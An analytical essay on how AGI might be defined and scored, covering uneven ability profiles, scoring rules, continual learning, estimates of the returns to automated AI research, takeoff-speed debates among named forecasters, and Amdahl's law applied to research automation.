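The points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth 4 points. Deduction and working out what another person knows are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to feedback are worth 1 each. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adapting to feedback and full marks for the rest, for a total of 7 out of 10.

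Graders decide whether a system can do each kind of task by using the best tests available at the time, not a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to inflate its score by training a model on the questions, but different graders can reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone dating AGI to the day a system reached 100 percent would therefore have to specify whose grading counts.

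Scores also stop rising at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 gets the full 10 points for mathematics, and so would a system that outdid every living mathematician. The total measures how much of the human range a system covers, but not how far the system exceeds it.

Nobody appears to have published a total for a model later than GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still gave only the two scores above. The 57 percent is therefore more than a year out of date, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of how close AI is to AGI now. In 2025 they thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. They may well have been right, but without new scores it is hard to know how close the latest models have come.

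#### Workarounds

A system can often use a strength to make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". One is to use the context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once, as a very large working memory in place of the missing long-term one. Programmers, for example, put an entire codebase into it. Similarly, developers connect models to search tools because the models don't reliably recall what they learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI arrives.

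There is a case for counting workarounds. People keep diaries, and doctors can look up a dose without being less competent. The harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, by preserving its earlier reasoning, was arguably a workaround of the same kind. Hendrycks and colleagues make a better argument about cost and scale. Long context windows are expensive, can overload the model's attention and, they say, fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. This is a claim about what the workaround can do, so a better workaround could prove it wrong. A judge could test the claim by giving a system a month-long job and letting it use any notes.

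### Always the first day at work

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage reflects a lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. People do this without trying. A new accountant who hears on Monday how the company formats its balance sheet will still know on Thursday, and after a year she will know many things that nobody wrote down. GPT-5 began each new conversation without what it had learned in earlier ones, unless somebody supplied the information again.

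According to The Week, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, told Business Insider in 2026 that using current AI is like working with a brilliant and extremely well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The comparison helps explain how a system can do well on exams and still be a poor substitute for an employee. Exams test what somebody knows on arrival, but much of an experienced employee's value comes from what she has learned since.

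Fixing this weakness could also plausibly produce a sudden improvement, because so much other work depends on learning on the job. If a developer found a good way for AI to do this, performance might improve on every task that takes longer than a few days. The developer could also, in principle, give every copy of the model what one copy had learned, which no company can do with new employees. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the solution might be a separate module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numbers set during training) in response to experience.

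But the improvement could come gradually. The battery divides memory storage into linking pieces of information, remembering the gist of a story and remembering exact wording, and each covers several kinds of task. An AI that can recall a grocery list from last week may be bad at retaining a new procedure. If better notes, longer context windows and partial updates each solve part of the problem, AI may at first retain what it learns over a day, then over a week, without a clear point at which it became able to learn from experience.

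### How the rule can make a moment

Suppose a system scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10 on five abilities, where 1 is the best possible score. Its developer then raises the last score to 0.90 and changes nothing else. A judge could summarize the five scores by their arithmetic mean, their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) or their minimum.

| Rule | Before the repair | After the repair |
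|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Geometric mean | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The system is the same in every row. The repair raises its arithmetic mean by 0.16 and its minimum score eightfold. If the threshold for AGI were 0.70, a judge using the mean would say that the system had already crossed it before the repair, while a judge using the minimum would say that the repair took it from far below the threshold to well above it. So whether anyone sees an AGI moment depends partly on the scoring rule.

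However, a strict rule produces a sudden jump only if the last serious weakness disappears suddenly, which depends on the technology. If the weak ability instead improved by 0.10 a year, the minimum would rise by 0.10 a year for seven years, then stop at 0.80 because a different ability had become the weakest. The arithmetic mean would rise by 0.02 a year. The geometric mean would rise fastest at the beginning, by about 0.09 in the first year and 0.02 in the eighth.

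Strict rules, such as scoring a model by its minimum or geometric mean, can also hide progress. In the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score on the ten-ability battery more than doubled, and the number of abilities with a score of zero fell from four to one. But the minimum and the geometric mean stayed at zero, because a single zero score makes both of them zero.

#### A score that penalizes imbalance

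Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, although they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which supports using a score closer to the minimum. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory storage, and say it would then have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

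Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the penalty into the score. His starting point is the generalized mean of the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It gives the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the stricter harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the lowest individual score as *p* falls without limit. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so a system does well only if its score stays high as *p* falls. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27 percent to 7 percent, and GPT-5 falls from 58 percent, the total Fourati uses, to 24 percent.

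He also simulated a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement was a rise in memory storage from 0 to 30 percent, and found that its score went up substantially. With the points in the table above, this change raises the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 60, but raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 54. A modest improvement in one weakness of a real model could therefore produce the kind of disagreement between the two rules shown in the worked example.

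There is a good case for penalizing imbalance. Psychologists can summarize a person's abilities with an average because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. AI systems' abilities don't go together in this way, so an average hides much more. When Fourati applied his measure to four other models on a separate set of 17 benchmarks, he also found that models with similar averages could have quite different scores once he penalized imbalance.

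When a system scores zero on any ability, however, his results depend heavily on the number he substitutes for the zero, and nothing about the system determines which number is right. He uses a millionth of a full score to keep the formula from breaking down, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent instead of zero. If he had used 1 percent, on the grounds that no test can measure ability more finely than that, the geometric mean would have been about 39 percent and the overall score about 36 percent instead of 24.

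Fourati points out that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, where two settings of the model reached about 10 and 18 percent. He takes this as a sign that his measure tracks something real. The match probably did not last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was scoring roughly 85 percent on those puzzles by February 2026. A system with no long-term memory storage can't reach even 40 percent on Fourati's measure, however well it does at everything else. Unless Google had largely solved the memory problem by then, Gemini's score on his measure would probably have been well below its ARC-AGI-2 score.

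Scores under strict rules also depend heavily on how finely someone divides the abilities. When Fourati recalculated GPT-5's reasoning score as a geometric mean of its five parts, weighted by their points, it fell from 70 percent to 19 percent. The cause was a zero for adaptation, which is worth only one of the full battery's 100 points. Anyone can lower a system's score by dividing abilities more finely until one part scores zero.

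The same would happen to people. A deaf professor might get no points for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then give her a total of zero, which would be a poor measure of her intelligence. Severe amnesia would be far more disabling in most jobs, yet a zero for memory would have the same effect on the total, because the formula treats all ten abilities alike. Strict rules are right to penalize AI that forgets everything, but only because memory matters for so much else.

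### The last task

Some definitions require AI to match people at every task. By the time a system qualified, it would be far better than people at most tasks, because its other abilities would have kept improving while the last one caught up.

Suppose an AI has ten skills, each of which doubles every year relative to a skilled person. The first reaches the human level now, the second in a year, and the tenth in nine years, when the first is at 512 times the human level. A judge who required all ten skills would declare AGI then, four years later than a judge who required only six. Real skills will improve less regularly, and some have a ceiling. For example, a skilled person already transcribes almost every word of a recording correctly, so an AI can't do it 512 times better. But as long as most skills keep improving after they pass the human level, the first AI to meet the stricter requirement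 will be at the human level in its weakest skill and above it in most others.

For that reason, part of the takeoff towards AI far more capable than people may already have happened by the time AGI in the strict sense arrives. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that AI progress might continue to accelerate. If it does, they argue, the picture of one transformative step caused by the introduction of human-level AGI "could be inaccurate", and a series of large changes across science and technology may be a better one.

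#### Can anyone answer the question at all?

Some researchers conclude from this that "when will AGI arrive?" has no answer. Sarma and colleagues make this argument in a review of AGI forecasting for the research organization RAND. Language models drafted most of the review's text under the direction of the four human authors. They argue that if AI's abilities stay uneven, there is no single quantity to track and no agreed way to combine many quantities into one, so a forecaster who gives a year is predicting something that nobody has defined.

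They reply that the objection doesn't work against every definition. If AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, no one has to weigh one ability against another, because falling short on any task is enough to rule a system out. This definition makes sense however uneven AI's abilities are, and AI doesn't yet meet it because it is still below that level on some tasks.

This is correct, but the definition sets a finishing line while giving almost no information about the distance to it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. The definition also requires judges to establish that there is no task left at which experts do better, which they can never do by testing a finite list. They can only say that people have been looking for such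 a task for some time without finding one.

People may also read "all tasks" differently. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. The time employers would need to put the machines to work may explain some of the gap, but the review also attributes such differences to how surveys frame the question.

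#### A high floor

Greg Brockman has proposed something in between. R&D World reports that earlier in 2026, when he thought OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", he predicted that AGI would arrive within the next couple of years and was "still going to be jagged". AI's weakest abilities would improve enough for it to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer, but it would still be much better at some of these tasks than others.

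This is a looser version of the minimum rule. Brockman leaves out physical work, says "almost" any task, and apparently asks only that AI be able to do the task, which need not mean doing it as well as an expert. His version fits the way people use AI better than an average does, since someone who delegates a whole project cares more about the worst step than the typical one. It also doesn't require an exhaustive search for the last task at which some expert is still ahead. But he doesn't say how high the floor is or how many exceptions "almost" allows, and until someone specifies both, the date could move by years.

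Brockman also described how a rising floor can feel sudden to a user. An engineer at OpenAI had been unable to get AI to do difficult low-level programming. With a newer model, he handed over a design document, and the AI wrote the program, tested its speed and improved it until it met his needs. Brockman called the change "slowly, slowly, slowly, all at once". He has a commercial interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible. AI that can do most of a job is of little use to an engineer who still has to redo the work himself, so he may not notice any progress until a fairly small improvement makes the whole job possible. Engineers in other fields would have the same experience at different times, as AI became able to do their work.

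Gary Marcus doubts that the floor will rise far enough. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he described models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when asked for three, and said such systems often have problems with things unlike their training data. If he is right, developers can fix any particular failure by training on it, but users will keep finding new ones, and "almost any task" will stay out of reach. The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is some evidence against him, since three of the four abilities on which GPT-4 scored zero improved within about two years. GPT-5 still scored zero on the fourth, memory, which would have to improve for the floor to be high on work that lasts longer than a day or two.

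## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

An AI that forgets last week's conversations could still be a good AI researcher, since much of that job is writing code and running experiments on computers. If it became good enough to replace human researchers, every improvement it made to AI would also make it a better researcher. This is the main reason to expect AI progress to speed up abruptly at that point.

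However, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore treats the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue in Good's argument. These returns are how much thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith writes that the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

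### The simplest model

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. *A* doubles when a laboratory can run twice as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips. Let *R* be all the research done so far. The model assumes that *A* = *R*ʳ, so doubling the total research doubles the software *r* times. It also assumes that AI does all the research, which makes the amount done each month proportional to *A*. Research then accumulates at the rate

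d*R*/d*t* = *cA* = *cR*ʳ

where *c* depends on the number of chips. If *r* is greater than 1, growth runs away, and the formula gives an infinite value after a finite time. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

To double *A*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one, but the AI doing it is twice as productive, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research and takes 0.89 times as long. At *r* = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long.

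Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself rule out explosive progress, because ideas get harder to find with or without it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about technology in general. Improvements can come faster even as each one takes more work, as long as the capacity for work grows faster than the amount each improvement requires.

Runaway growth can also begin gradually. If the first doubling takes 12 months at *r* = 1.2, the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months. Someone working with noisy data from real systems could easily mistake this for steady exponential growth. The formula reaches infinity only after about nine years, and it would stop describing real systems long before then.

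The initial speed of progress is separate from *r*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that soon after AI can do the whole job, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If this cut the doubling time from twelve months to one, then even at *r* = 0.7 the software would double five times within ten months, a 32-fold improvement, with each doubling taking longer than the last. AI could therefore cross a threshold very quickly even if the feedback loop eventually died out.

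#### What the model leaves out

Researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate work. Economists allow for this with a fuller equation, which goes back to Charles Jones's work on economic growth in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *θA*^(−*β*)*E*^*λ*

Here *E* is research effort, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, *λ* measures how much is lost by working in parallel, and *θ* sets the overall pace. The returns to research are *r* = *λ*/*β*, and the threshold is still 1. But for a given *r*, a lower *λ* makes the acceleration more gradual. In a July 2026 report on such limits for the research group Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that they could delay a singularity even after AI has automated the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his report.

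The model also leaves out experiments' need for computing power and any tasks that still need a person, both of which would slow the loop. It omits growth in the number of chips, which would speed up the loop, because better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips. It also holds *r* constant, although *r* must fall as software approaches its limits.

### Estimates of *r*

The best-documented estimate comes from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much stronger each change makes it. The paper converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates *r* at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 percent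 range of roughly 0.54 to 1.12. Runaway growth is therefore possible but somewhat unlikely if AI research resembles chess programming.

The median estimates were above 1 in four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward), linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles. For computer vision, a common figure is about 1.4. However, the researchers had only a single average growth rate of software efficiency for each field, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published relevant papers. None of the four results was statistically distinguishable from 1. Two of them also don't measure the quantity used in the model. The computer vision data, for example, show how efficiently developers can train a system, while the model is based on how efficiently they can run one.

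Software seems to have much higher returns than the rest of the economy. A study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an *r* of about 0.32 for the United States as a whole, and Epoch AI got about 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. In a later Forethought report on the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

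*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method for modern AI. If progress has been steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives an *r* of 1. But the published estimates of software progress it reviews vary widely. One estimate, for the initial training of the largest models, is 2.5 times a year, which would make *r* about 0.8. Another, for all the software together, is ten times a year, which would make *r* about 2.1.

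The table shows what different values of *r* imply if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Where the value comes from | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for six doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | US economy | 4.4 times as long | About 2,000 years |
| 0.7 | Illustration | 1.35 times as long | 14 years |
| 0.83 | Stockfish | 1.15 times as long | 9 years |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | The same | 6 years |
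| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden's central value | 0.89 times as long | 4.6 years |
| 1.4 | Computer vision | 0.82 times as long | 3.9 years |

Estimates of *r* for software fall on both sides of 1, and the data are too poor to show which side is right. But over the first 64-fold improvement, using Stockfish's value instead of computer vision's makes a difference of only a little more than a factor of two. The initial speedup when AI takes over the research could matter more. The exact value of *r* becomes decisive only if the loop continues for many more doublings.

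### How strong the loop is now

These estimates describe what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute (the computing power used to train models). In their model, this happens if

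*r* × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better software) > 1

Each of the three terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1 percent change in another. Full automation would not guarantee that the product exceeds 1, so Good's "unquestionably" does not follow.

To put numbers on this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI produces the index. Based on past trends, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop then sustains itself as long as each additional point increases research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

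The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", although they appear to be getting stronger.

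This conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. Employees reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Staff time is also only one part of research, so total effort would rise by less. Both factors make the loop weaker than it would be at 9 percent per point. But 9 percent is an average. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, those points were worth about 19 percent each, which is above the threshold. And if software efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. In a research note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

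The laboratories could narrow the range considerably by publishing what they know. For example, Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on how much of each research budget goes on running AI researchers. They would also like a randomized trial measuring how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity.

#### Naam's estimate

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much wider. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on the economists' figures. Most of this difference could come from the estimate of how much AI has raised research productivity since early 2025. The economists use a factor of four, but their formula would give Naam's range with a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6.

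Naam's evidence on how much AI can do alone comes mainly from OpenAI's data on its models' work on real research tasks. The models succeeded without human help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80 percent at a task length of roughly 15 minutes, which Naam compares with the roughly four hours expected from GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores. Anthropic's data showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of research tasks, but completing none autonomously. In November, Naam used newer data from OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecasts and real work was widening.

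These figures are good evidence that people still do an essential part of the research. They are weak evidence about *r*, which concerns what happens after AI takes over the research. They also don't show how much AI speeds up research in the meantime, since a researcher who has to step in now and then may still finish much sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study of Anthropic, which appeared after Naam's September article, estimated the recent pace of progress at about twice the earlier rate.

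#### Spurts

The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. They note that several observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit of research. If so, AI may quickly make the improvements within its reach and then leave the rest to people.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate while AI was making improvements of this kind, and an observer could mistake the spurt for the start of an explosion. *From Grind to Grasp* therefore counts the process as recursive self-improvement only if AI systems keep building better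 successors with less work over a whole series of generations.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Long before anyone could estimate the loop's strength, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about how AI would pass the point where the loop sustains itself. Yudkowsky expects AI to pass it suddenly. He has compared this to a nuclear pile in which each splitting atom sets off, on average, slightly fewer than one other atom until the builders add a little more uranium. The added uranium is no different from the rest, but it raises the average above one, and the reaction then grows by itself.

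His other main example is the human brain, which has much the same basic design as a chimpanzee's and yet took people to the Moon. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he points out that human brains work far better than those of other primates in an extremely wide range of environments, including many that natural selection never prepared them for. If a modest change in design can make so much difference, AI might go quickly from limited usefulness to far surpassing people.

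Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, made the opposite case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone built an AI that was extremely good at improving AI, somebody would build one that was slightly worse at it. Companies would put the weaker system to work as soon as it was profitable, so it would already have changed the world by the time the better one arrived. He thought the chimpanzee was a poor comparison, because evolution did not select for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage.

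The economists' model gives Christiano's argument some support. Let *G* be the strength of the loop, the product that has to exceed 1. If people and chips alone would produce steady progress, feedback multiplies its long-run rate by 1/(1−*G*), because a 1 percent improvement leads to a further *G* percent, which leads to another *G*² percent, and so on. Progress would eventually be twice as fast at *G* = 0.5, two and a half times as fast at 0.6 (the equivalent of 9 percent per point), five times as fast at 0.8 and ten times as fast at 0.9. A loop that strengthens gradually would therefore speed progress up a great deal before it became self-sustaining.

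The same calculation shows that Yudkowsky's argument depends on a large, sudden rise in *G*. If a single discovery, such as a way for AI to keep learning on the job, raised *G* from 0.5 to 1.2 within a few months, there would be little warning, because the higher rates take time to build up. The dispute is partly about whether discoveries of that size are still to be made, which we can't tell from the strength of today's loop.

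#### The output-doubling test

Christiano proposed a test to tell the two views apart. Takeoff is slow, in his sense, if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than twenty years to double. So even a "slow" takeoff would involve faster world growth than anyone alive has seen, and it would be very hard to miss.

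The test has the advantage of needing no definition of AGI. But it measures economic output, which depends on how quickly people put AI to use as well as on how quickly AI improves. AI could improve smoothly inside a few laboratories and have little effect on output until it was far more capable than people. Output might then jump so quickly that no four-year doubling came first, and the takeoff would count as fast under the test. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which AI progress accelerates on tasks that are easy to check, including AI research, but not on most of the work the economy values.

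### Christiano in November 2026

By November 2026, Christiano expected continuous progress to be very fast. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence would exist within a year if developers did not slow down. He meant AI that would be much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

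In interview remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said he had been most obviously wrong about speed, because things had moved "way faster than I anticipated". He changed his mind partly because of AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and partly because of evidence from METR and Anthropic. He read that evidence as consistent with the pace of progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months, despite diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

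BetaKit (2026) reported that Christiano made the comparison with mathematics in more detail in a public lecture in Toronto that month. AI had produced a surge of new mathematics in October that, in his view, surpassed the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning was messier and depended more on computing power, but said it was also attracting far more money and attention. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within the next four years. According to the introduction to his lectures, he expected much faster gains within a year or two as AI began to automate AI research.

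His one in three is a judgment, not the output of a model. He told the Toronto audience that for the related risk of an AI takeover there is no quantitative model and no set of similar past cases, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion. The analogy with mathematics is also incomplete, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing a new way of training AI may take weeks of expensive experiments.

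This is compatible with the view that a slightly worse system comes first. Progress is continuous if each system is only a little better than the last, and fast if the systems follow each other quickly. Suppose that *A* doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. *A* never jumps, but ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take just under two years. Institutions that need a year to react to each doubling would be late from the second one on.

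His forecast, however, makes the test he proposed in 2018 harder to meet. World output was nowhere near doubling in four years when he made the forecast. If superintelligence arrived within a year and the economy doubled within a year soon afterwards, there would be no time for a complete four-year doubling first. He could still be right about both if superintelligence took several years to transform factories, mines, power stations and the rest of the physical economy.

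### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an interview published on November 27. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Patel gives Erdil's figure as around 20 percent, while Erdil said 10 to 20 percent over the next three years.

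They disagree over one premise, the software-only singularity. Erdil described it as a loop in which AI improves itself by using a fixed pool of computing power more and more efficiently. The data is also roughly fixed, apart from what AI generates. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, so that perhaps ten years of progress take six months. In the model's terms, the loop has to stay above 1 for many doublings with no new chips. Erdil, who co-wrote the paper behind Epoch AI's estimate for Stockfish, thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence in this.

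Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and otherwise perhaps in 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and he expects many weaknesses of current AI, such as needing a lot of data to learn, to "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so the two disagree about the most likely future much more than a reader would guess from their probabilities for 2029.

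But both think that the difference between their probabilities is not huge and that, on either figure, society needs a serious plan for how AI might transform the world. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty might be necessary. A 20 percent chance of an explosion would be reason enough to prepare for one, so someone deciding whether to prepare doesn't have to settle who is right.

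Other forecasters had been closer to Erdil. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction, gave 8 percent. Both groups were answering a different question, and they answered it before the developments that alarmed Christiano.

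### Patel's replies

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers readers who doubted that AI could do AI research. Cindy Wu had objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI can't cheat on, and in producing the data to go with them. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements on one measure also tend to carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

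This reply supports the model's assumption that research effort rises with the quality of AI. It doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because we could measure progress perfectly and still not know how much work the next improvement will take.

His reply about data is more relevant to *r*. If progress depended on data that only experts in other fields could supply, more AI researchers would not help much. Patel paid for a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do this work themselves, so automated researchers presumably could too.

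Cunningham and colleagues suspect, however, that filtering is a one-time boost, since the same bad text can only be removed once. If so, further research will achieve less than past progress suggests, and *r* will eventually fall as such improvements run out. But they think it may be easier to keep expanding the data for later stages of training, and AI could help produce it.

Patel predicts that automated research will make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. If software used to double once a year, this means six doublings in twelve months. The pace at the start would have to be 14 times the old one if *r* is 0.7, six times if *r* is 1, and 4.6 times if *r* is 1.2. In the essay that provoked the objections, which Noahpinion quotes, Patel estimates that each automated researcher will do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a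 human, because it works faster and never stops. His forecast could come true even if *r* is only 0.7, as long as 50 times as much work yields at least 14 times as much progress.

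## How the weakest skills set the pace of automated research

Patel's 50-fold estimate assumes that AI can do a researcher's whole job. But improving a model takes a chain of tasks, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest. As OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the process, researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and then add the improvement to one of the company's main models.

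Uneven skills matter more for the research threshold than for most other uses of AI. A company can sell an AI that writes excellent code and is poor at everything else. But excellent code doesn't lead to a better model if nobody has worked out what to test or what the results mean.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, and the same arithmetic applies to research. Let *f* be the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take people, and let *s* be how many times faster AI does that part. Then

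speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

The denominator is the project's new length as a fraction of its old length. The table is for a project that used to take 1,000 days and an AI that works 100 times as fast as people (*s* = 100).

| Share of the work AI does | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 500 | 5 | 505 | 2 |
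| 90 percent | 100 | 9 | 109 | 9 |
| 99 percent | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 50 |
| All | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

If AI does half the work on a project that would take people 1,000 days, the project goes only about twice as fast. An AI that worked a million times as fast as people would barely improve on that, because people would still need 500 days for their half. If this twofold gain arrived over several years, it would be hard to tell apart from the effect of hiring more staff or buying more chips.

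Each percentage point of the work that AI takes over saves the same 9.9 days, but the last points speed up research far more than the first. The first point shortens the project from 1,000 days to about 990, while the last shortens it from 19.9 days to 10, which doubles the speed. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the original work every six months. Research is then twice as fast after two and a half years, nine times as fast after four and a half, and 100 times as fast after five. Someone who watched only the pace of progress would see an AGI moment in the final six months, although AI had been taking over the work at a constant rate.

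However, the last tasks are probably last because they are the hardest. If the share left to people halves every six months instead, the speed-up goes from 2 to 3.9, 7.5 and 13.9, and eventually levels off towards 100. Progress becomes much faster, but there is no final jump. Under Amdahl's law, such a jump happens only if AI takes over the last human tasks at about the same time. That could happen if they all depend on one missing ability, such as learning on the job.

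Research can also accelerate greatly while people still do some of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the choice of direction at a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and argues that the gains would compound even if Claude never developed good judgment about research. If people kept 5 percent of the work and AI did the rest 100 times as fast, research would go about 17 times as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anyone who waits for full automation could therefore miss most of the change.

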